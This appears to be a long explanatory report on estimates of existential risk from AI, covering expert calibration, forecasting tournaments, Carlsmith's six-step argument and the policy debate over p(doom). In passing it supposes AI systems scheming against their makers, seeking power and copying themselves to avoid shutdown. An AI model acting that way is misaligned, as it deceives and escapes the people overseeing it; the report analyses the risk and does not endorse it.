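In a 2023 study of longer-range forecasts, Tetlock and three colleagues scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 that looked five, ten and 25 years ahead. They chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. So expertise can help over 25 years, but only on some questions, and it is hard to say in advance which. Forecasters in 1988 could also learn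 from several past cases of nuclear proliferation, whereas there are no past cases of AI takeover.

Forecasts by large groups have a much better record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, covering periods from hours to years. The forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, though they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects. A crowd can be well calibrated on ordinary questions even when most of its members are not, so this record doesn't show that one person's quoted p(doom) is accurate.

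### Cooke's test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, which he calls the classical model, for deciding which experts to listen to in an expert elicitation. The experts first answer about ten test questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should be 90% sure that the truth lies between the low and high values, and should think it equally likely to be above or below the middle one.

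If her ranges are right, then over many questions 5% of the true values will fall below the low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high value. Call these expected shares *p₁* to *p₄*, and the shares that actually occur *s₁* to *s₄*. For *n* questions, the mismatch is

2n × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

A perfect match gives a mismatch of zero. Cooke converts the mismatch into a score, the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. By convention, an expert who scores below 5% fails.

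The test isn't very strict. On ten questions, an expert should expect the truth to fall outside her ranges about once. If it falls outside four times, twice on each side, and the other six true answers split evenly around her middle values, she scores about 10% and passes. If it falls outside five times, twice below and three times above, and the other five split three and two, she scores about 1.4% and fails.

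Even so, when Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in 2018, covering about 320 experts on subjects from volcanoes to disease, they found that only about three in ten passed. The experts were answering questions in their own fields, in a procedure designed to help them think clearly about uncertainty. Experts who fail are usually overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow.

The method then gives more weight to experts who pass and whose ranges are narrow enough to be informative, and little or none to the rest. In most of the 33 studies, this produced better forecasts than weighting everyone equally, even on test questions that Colson and Cooke had held back when setting the weights, so a short test can help to find the better experts.

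None of the four people whose estimates this report traced in detail gave theirs as part of such a test. If they resemble Cooke's experts, each has about a three in ten chance of being well calibrated. That figure is only a rough guide, because giving a range for the thickness of an ice sheet is different from giving a single probability of extinction. Test questions also work best when they resemble the real one, so someone could ask Hinton for ranges on next year's AI benchmarks and company revenues. His answers would show whether he tends to be overconfident, but not whether he is right about extinction.

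### Old predictions of when AI would arrive

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. That is soon enough to interest people, but far enough away that few are likely to check whether the prediction came true.

In 2016 Katja Grace found a spreadsheet error behind Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the conclusion was mistaken. Their public data also didn't record who was an expert. The paper therefore doesn't support the claim that AI researchers predict the future of their field no better than amateurs.

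The 15-to-25-year pattern still affects how people interpret newer surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) asks whether researchers have moved their dates earlier because of real evidence or are just continuing the old habit. The combined forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 2047, 24 years away, which fits the pattern. But AI has since passed many milestones earlier than those researchers expected, which makes it more likely that they were responding to real evidence.

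McCluskey recalled that many superforecasters in the 2022 tournament suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. That was a reasonable argument from history, but it led them to underestimate the progress that followed. A sceptic's low p(doom) can depend on this argument, just as a high one can depend on an overexcited forecast, so it helps to know which parts of either estimate come from a guess about when AI will reach a given level.

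### How people arrive at the numbers

When an estimate can't be checked, the method used to make it is some guide to its quality. In 2020 Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods people had used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards, from one person's opinion to surveys, structured elicitation and mathematical models. They judged each method on its rigour, how well it handled uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources could use it, and how useful it was for communication and policy. They found no single best method, and found that people who study existential risk often relied on poorly made estimates when better methods existed.

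Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, replied in the same journal later that year. He re-examined the ten methods in their review and found that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. Asking for one person's opinion takes almost no effort, while building a detailed risk model can take years. Baum added that only some decisions require a probability of catastrophe, a point that is part of the dispute over using these numbers in policy.

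By this standard, most of the famous figures come from the method that takes the least effort. Christiano answered the Bankless hosts within a two-minute segment, while one tournament participant spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single question about pandemics. Christiano had thought about AI for years before the interview, so those two minutes understate the work behind his answer, but listeners couldn't see that work until he published his list five days later.

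A more laborious estimate breaks the question into steps. Hadshar's post cites one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, about powerful AI systems that can plan and act on their own. He gave a 65% chance that such systems would become possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that people would then have strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use, and a 65% chance that some of the dangerous ones would then seek power in ways that cause enormous damage. Each step assumes the ones before it, so multiplying the four gives his probability of such damage, about 14%. After further steps, he arrived at 5% for an existential catastrophe.

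An estimate can still be inaccurate when the question is broken into steps. If the right value for each of Carlsmith's four probabilities is 1.25 times his, the right product is about 2.4 times his, or 33%. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out. If he left out a whole route to disaster, his total would be too low even if all four probabilities were right. But breaking the question up lets readers find which step they disagree with, and some steps can be tested much sooner than the final answer. LEAP already scores forecasts on questions like his first one, about what AI will be able to do.

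## Why do informed people give numbers hundreds of times apart?

After four months of debate in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts were still about as far apart as before. Some readers thought they hadn't talked enough. Scott Alexander suspected that many of them were new to the arguments about AI, and they had dozens of other questions to discuss. In April and May 2023 the organisers brought together 22 people to discuss AI alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that half of the participants started with a median of 25% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the other half with a median of 0.10%, a 250-fold difference. Eight weeks later the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

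### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute picked these people because they disagreed, so the 250-fold gap doesn't show how far apart two informed people typically are. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

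In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the organisers asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century in history. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Everyone argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

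Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments don't seem to explain all of the drop. Three of the six said they were reacting to the release of GPT-4 and to politicians and the public taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which is still a bad outcome. Among the sceptics, one corrected a typo, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

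Takeover was a separate matter because the study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or collapse. Collapse meant a population under a million or a world economy under $1 trillion a year, lasting at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive in a rich world wouldn't count. One reader, who otherwise shared the concerned group's views, found the focus on extinction confusing because he thought extremely bad outcomes in general were perhaps five times as likely as extinction. Josh Rosenberg (Jhrosenberg on the forum) replied that the definition included collapse and that some key concerned people had agreed to it. That only partly answers the objection, because most takeovers that people survive wouldn't count as collapse.

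### What they still disagreed about

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the concerned participants in 2023 were still worried. The tournament had suggested that it might, because the experts who best predicted other people's forecasts, and so perhaps understood their opponents better, gave lower risks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the best fifth of experts at this task gave 1.1% for extinction from any cause by 2100, and the worst fifth gave 32%.

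The groups also agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next:

- how long it would take AI to go from there to being far better than humans at everything that matters
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
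- whether killing every last person would be hard even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

More general differences lay behind these. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous first.

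The organisers hoped to find a question that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. Such a question is called a crux. To see how the study measured one, take its example of a worried participant who gives catastrophe 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain event happens by 2030. If it does, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. The average, weighted by how likely each answer is, is

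0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A forecaster's present estimate of the risk has to equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If she expected the answer to make her less worried on average, she should already be less worried. A good crux, meaning a question whose answer would change her estimate, is therefore one that could move it a long way in either direction.

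Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Economic growth and progress in many AI abilities, which people often argue about, weren't strong cruxes. Even the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios in the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel was only fivefold, far less than 250-fold.

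Another strong crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and his co-authors think this is mostly sensible, because if people you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. It also means part of each person's estimate depends on whom they trust.

### Longer periods and broader disasters

The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The median probability they gave for at least one of several bad outcomes from AI was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and very low human well-being.

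This question covered both a longer period and more kinds of disaster, so we can't tell from it which of the two brought the groups together. The organisers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio was much smaller than 250, but the gap in percentage points was bigger than before, so including more kinds of disaster doesn't produce agreement by itself.

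Asking about a longer period seems to narrow the gap more. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. In 2023, the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, between 2% and 3% would fall before 2100.

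So the sceptics were more concerned than 0.12% suggests, and many found their own forecasts worryingly high. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. But nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and both groups may have given probabilities near a third partly because neither had much evidence.

### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

A different explanation comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey by Severin Field. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew various technical terms. Despite its title, the survey covers these ratings, not probabilities.

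Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that we could always turn it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the other saw AI as an agent that might resist control. Not all respondents fit neatly into one group, though. 
While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

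The sceptical respondents knew less about AI safety. Even across the whole survey, only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It means that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. (The survey's abstract says that only 21% had *heard* of the term, but its table shows that at least 37% knew a little about it.) Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

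The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those answers. About ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the survey, and they would know the vocabulary and be worried. People may also learn the vocabulary because they are worried. When Field had respondents read short texts, some by well-known people warning about AI, their opinions hardly changed. The sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on it, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.

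Unfamiliarity could still affect the estimates of the many researchers who have never looked at the subject, but it does little to explain why those who have looked at it disagree.

### Disagreement within the groups

By ratio, the sceptics disagreed with each other more than with the concerned group. Their first estimates ran from 0.0000001% to 3%, a 30-million-fold range, while the concerned group's ran from 4% to 65%, a much wider spread in percentage points. Very small probabilities produce enormous ratios, but someone who says one in a million may not expect a different future from someone who says one in a billion.

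Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that seven of the tournament's 163 participants gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of exactly 0. They may have been rounding, but taken literally, zero is an extreme claim because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

In one set of answers, AI experts put the probability of extinction within a few years anywhere from one in 100 billion to one in ten. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal suggests that one cause of such variation is that the question has no natural limits. If you have no idea how many people live in Tanzania, you still know it's more than ten thousand and fewer than a few billion, which limits how wrong you can be. Nothing similar stops a guess about extinction from being a million times too low.

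There is no pattern in past deaths from which to extrapolate the chance of AI extinction, and even good data wouldn't necessarily bring the estimates closer together. Researchers have counted the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and found that they follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a chance of about three in a billion over 50 years. But the largest attack in the data killed some seven orders of magnitude fewer people than that. If the pattern changes slightly for larger attacks, the chance could be a thousand times lower.

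titotal also describes a humility bias. Ask a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and he may say that he knows nothing about volcanoes, that 99% confidence would be arrogant, and that he'll therefore go with 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his modesty has made him wrong by a factor of 700. This is a good warning for anyone whose p(doom) is high mainly because they don't want to sound overconfident. It doesn't show that such estimates are too high, though. The bias inflates the probability of unlikely events, and whether an AI catastrophe is unlikely is what people disagree about.

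People with the same information can also give different numbers because they treat what they don't know differently. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have stars. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, you might reasonably say 1/6, since you know of only one. If they ask whether a star *could* come up, you might say 4/6. Someone who thinks each unknown side is equally likely to have a star or not would say 5/12. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers and a worried researcher who counts every danger she can't rule out may differ in the same way.

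### Percentages and odds

The format of the question can matter much more than any of this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's test on members of the public, 912 college graduates gave percentages. People from the same sample later completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing ten events for comparison, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

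| Median answer, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The two rows are easy to mix up. titotal quotes both correctly but then compares the 5% with one in 30 million, which is the figure for extinction from AI alone.

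These answers can't both be close to what people believed, and perhaps neither is. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the institute's post about its plans, says that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them far too much weight once someone makes them think about them. A survey about extinction does that, which is a reason to expect the percentages to be too high. But someone who has just read about lightning and presidents may give a number that is too low.

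The "1 in" wording may also have affected the answers. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%", though the two are equal. Someone who wants to say "possible, but very unlikely" might therefore write 0.1% as a percentage but odds much smaller than one in a thousand. This effect alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 750,000, so the examples probably caused much of the difference. A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed testing this by pairing percentages with very unlikely examples and odds with ordinary ones, such as a die landing on five.

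### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith's six-step estimate of a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI that plans and acts on its own shows how people can reach very different numbers without giving a strange answer at any step. The table lists the six steps, as summarised in EA Crux Project's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, and its last column gives an invented set of slightly higher answers.

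| Step | Carlsmith | Product so far | Slightly higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI is possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 92% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 46% |
| Some of the dangerous ones seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% | 75% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 46% |
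| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | | **10.4%** |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, at least doubling it. As the last column shows, he could have got there by adding only six to 12 percentage points to each of the first five answers. Few people could say with confidence that an answer should be 40% rather than 46%.

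Superforecasters seem to disagree with him mostly about the later steps. Without the first step, his original figures give about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such AI is feasible. The tournament superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070, was 1%. Some of the gap exists because extinction is a narrower event than existential catastrophe. Doubts about whether powerful AI will arrive can't explain much of the gap, because the sceptics of 2023, most of them superforecasters, gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2100.

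Suppose two people disagree moderately at every step, but neither gives an extreme probability. One gives each of the six steps a 75% chance, and the other gives each 30%. The first ends up with 0.75⁶, or about 18%, and the second with 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. Their final estimates are 244 times apart, almost the same ratio as between the two groups at the start of the 2023 project.

The size of the final error depends heavily on whether the errors at each step are in the same direction. If someone's answer at each of the six steps is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the final number is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7 (1.5 to the power of √6). If the errors are all in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 1.5⁶, or more than 11. The errors probably aren't independent, because someone who expects the world to change slowly will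 tend to give lower answers at most of the steps, and someone thinking of the extinct mammals will tend to give higher ones.

### Does splitting the question make the answer too low?

Some people who are more worried than Carlsmith object that his method produces low numbers whatever the subject. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In the standard example, which titotal also uses, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. Silver therefore put Trump's overall chance at 2% in August 2015, but Trump went on to win the nomination.

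Silver's most likely mistake was in the later stages. If Trump survived the first few, that would show he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances in the next stage should have been well above 50%. Estimates about AI could go wrong in the same way. If dangerous systems have already done enormous damage and nobody has managed to stop them, humanity is probably worse at controlling AI than we now expect, so the fifth step should get a higher probability than we would be inclined to give it today. Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the earlier ones, but it is hard to imagine such a future fully when choosing a number.

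People may also avoid answers close to 100%. If six steps each really have a 95% chance, the chance that all six happen is about 74%. A cautious person who writes 80% for each gets 26%.

These are good reasons to distrust a product of six guesses, but they don't show that a single overall guess is better. Events that need many steps are less likely, and anyone who ignored the stages in earlier elections would have overrated candidates like Herman Cain, who led some polls and then faded. The same bias can also make doom seem too likely. A pessimist could list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, give each a 75% chance, and conclude that the chance of doom is 82%.

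Asking forecasters for both the probability of each step and the overall probability is a useful check. In 2023 Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, collected their probabilities for each of Carlsmith's premises and, as a single question, for an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) links to the individual reviews and a spreadsheet of each forecaster's probabilities. If a forecaster's six answers multiply to 1% but she would give 5% when asked directly, she has made a mistake somewhere, and she will probably learn more from looking for it than from either number.

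## Should experts state such numbers, and should policymakers use them?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on numbers like these. They accept that such forecasts may help researchers, companies and anyone making a private decision. But when a law limits people's freedom, they argue, the government owes those people reasons they can examine.

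They write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, anyone would ask for the evidence. They think a forecaster can answer a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past cases, by deriving the number from a theory, or by asking people to trust her judgement. They argue that none of the three works for AI extinction.

### Similar cases in the past

An insurer estimates your chance of crashing your car from the accidents of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. The insurer has to decide which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor guess that this choice might change the result by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to forecast. When forecasters asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, and they had to use broader classes, such as failed negotiations. For AI extinction,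 people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that many of the most serious risks have no clear reference class. Her *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting that year's American election from the results before 1804, but still thought such forecasts worth attempting. She also describes a question that Metaculus opened on 11 December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Forecasters put the probability at 34% four days later, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an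 article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

Her example is a good answer to people who think forecasts of single events are worthless, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who already accept that political events have some useful precedents. The forecasters in her example could draw on a long history of wars, and they learned the outcome within 11 weeks.

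Forecasting smaller AI disasters might help, because people can check those forecasts and may learn something from them about larger disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a thousand deaths to a tenth of humanity. But extrapolating from smaller disasters to extinction is unreliable even for terrorism, where researchers have data on thousands of attacks.

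### A theory to calculate from

In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Narayanan and Kapoor say that scientists can make a similar calculation for asteroids. They can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the assumption that it will need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less reliable, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control.

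Hickman answers that a government has to divide its money between asteroids, climate change and AI even if it can't calculate each risk equally well. She argues that a solid case for a very unlikely disaster may be less useful than many speculative cases for a larger danger. She is right that a risk doesn't become small because nobody can calculate it. But calling AI the larger danger assumes what the forecast is supposed to establish.

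A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that to judge a law, a government needs to know how much the law would change the risk. With asteroids, it can start from the risk if nobody does anything. AI has no such baseline, the reader said, because people have to build it before it can be dangerous, and companies already try to make their systems controllable to satisfy customers.

### A forecaster's judgement

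The third option is to trust the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in the 2022 tournament a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave numbers too small to see on the organisers' graph. The participants' written reasons didn't reassure them. Some imagined an AI that accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

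A forecaster's good record might justify trusting their estimate without an explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't believe that aliens were coming just because the person saying so was good at predicting elections. The tournament's results support them so far, since accuracy on its short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

They also argue that a forecaster's good record can hide a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always states it, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

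This calculation is less damaging than it looks, because the two forecasters answer different questions and only about one question in a hundred concerns an event below 1%, so luck on the others hides the difference. Asking only about rare events would expose a serious exaggeration much sooner. A few hundred questions could be enough to catch a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only about 5%. But nobody has hundreds of settled questions that resemble AI extinction.

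Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can show commitment to the cause. Some scoring rules also infinitely penalize a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the high end of her range. This last point is only partly right, because someone who thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the correct probability should say about 5%, and a rule that leads her to say so isn't making her exaggerate.

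### Alexander's defence of probabilities for single events

None of this means that a probability for a single event is meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor "largely agree" on this with Scott Alexander's earlier post, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

Alexander's main example is Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters. If they say a president has a 17% chance of impeachment, the number is useful because their forecasts are well calibrated. An oil trader who relied on them would do better over the years than one who guessed. If someone objects that such a number isn't really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

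He also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows. You should give heads a 50% chance if you know a coin is fair, and also if you know it's biased but not in which direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind the number can ask. He says that someone who knew nothing about AI should put the chance of it destroying the world at 50%. If that seems absurd, it's because you do know something, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

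The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, by Chugg and Masrani, responds to all five of Alexander's arguments and is especially hostile to his use of 50% for someone who knows nothing. That use has a real problem, because AI might exterminate humanity, enslave it or do neither, and such a person can't give 50% to all three. But Alexander doesn't need the 50%, because he only needs people to admit that they have some relevant knowledge, and almost everyone does.

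The Cosmos Institute makes the better objection that people treat p(doom) as a rough heuristic when someone challenges it, and as a serious number when they want to multiply it by the value of humanity's future. It also cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability. Someone who describes AI extinction as "a new technology going wrong" will give a different number from someone who describes it as "a more intelligent species arriving", even if both are only reporting their beliefs. We can't use Samotsvety's record to choose between these descriptions.

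### The number behind a decision

Refusing to give a number doesn't remove the need to judge how big the risk is. Suppose a government will spend up to $1 million to save a life, and a programme costing $8 billion would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. With eight billion lives at stake, the programme meets that standard if the risk is above one in 100,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

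Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the government may doubt that the programme would work, or may reject the whole calculation. They compare the calculation to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God the rational choice. When billions of lives are at stake, almost any programme can pass a cost-benefit test, and they warn that even a 1% estimate can seem to justify stopping AI development. These are fair reasons to distrust the calculation, but a government that ignores the result still has to decide how much caution is enough.

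Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that suit a range of possible risks and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". But this test rejects any policy that does some harm and helps only if the danger is real, however great that danger might be. In a comment on the essay, a reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to be good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much, and she is right that this claim is also a forecast.

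Stating numbers also lets readers find inconsistencies that they couldn't find if an expert said only "very unlikely". Hickman unintentionally gives an example. She imagines a sceptic who puts AI catastrophe at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack that would justify an estimate of one in a thousand implies a current estimate of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's figure.

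Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, argued in 2026 that society already has ways of taking subjective judgements seriously. A single company doesn't go bankrupt often enough for anyone to measure a rate, but investors still factor the possibility into its share price. That price comes from many people's guesses, yet official institutions accept it. Grace asks what else could turn such judgements into numbers that institutions will use.

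The comparison with investors works best against the claim that institutions can't use subjective probabilities at all. But investors lose money when they guess badly, as a reader of Grace's post objected, and they can learn from thousands of other companies. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so a market can't correct extinction estimates in the same way.

A policymaker may not need a precise number. *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough reason to try to pause AI, and that differences above that level generally don't change what to do. Another post there, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, puts the threshold for urgent research and precautions at a 1% chance that within a decade we develop technology humanity might not survive. By that threshold,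 whether the risk is 10% or 50% hardly matters, but the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts does, because their median estimates of 0.38% and 3% fall on either side of 1%.

Policymakers may also misunderstand the numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say 15% is about a thousand times higher than any number they would call optimistic. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and policymakers then turn those numbers back into vague fears.

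### Should people who fear AI stop saying p(doom)?

Isaac King and Eliezer Yudkowsky both take the danger seriously but want people to stop exchanging p(doom) estimates. King thinks the term is ambiguous and persuades nobody. He argues that most people find explicit probabilities strange, and if they hear one attached to another strange claim, they may reject both for good. Campaigners warned about climate change and nuclear war without building their case on such numbers. He would tell a general audience "It's risky" and get people used to probabilities with easier examples, such as a 60% chance of going to a party. He also thinks p(doom) has become a sign of group membership, which makes it easier to dismiss everyone worried about AI as a "doomer".

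One commenter replied that saying "It's risky" invites the answer that all technologies are risky and we're still alive, and saw no way to counter that answer without probabilities. That seems right for a long argument, but someone giving a short warning may never have to respond to that objection.

Yudkowsky objects to using p(doom) in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He wants estimates that depend on what people do. He also says that two people who give the same number may imagine completely different futures, that most people have no training in giving probabilities, and that forcing an intuition into a number may distort it. In practice, he says, the number serves as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

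That question has problems too, because most policies reduce a risk without removing it. One commenter asked whether Yudkowsky meant a policy that leaves a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of extinction, which he could answer only with the kind of number he wanted to avoid.

Another commenter argued that anyone trying to prevent AI takeover should have a model that gives at least a rough probability. This person constantly thinks about the risk under particular conditions, such as whether AI systems are scheming (pretending to share their makers' goals while secretly pursuing their own). Suppose there is a 30% chance of scheming, and the chance of takeover is 40% with scheming and 5% without it, which gives an overall p(doom) of 15.5%. Halving the chance of takeover with scheming would lower the total risk by six percentage points (0.3 × 0.2), while halving the chance without scheming would lower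 it by less than two (0.7 × 0.025). A researcher who could do only one of these should work on scheming, which she couldn't have learned from the overall figure alone.

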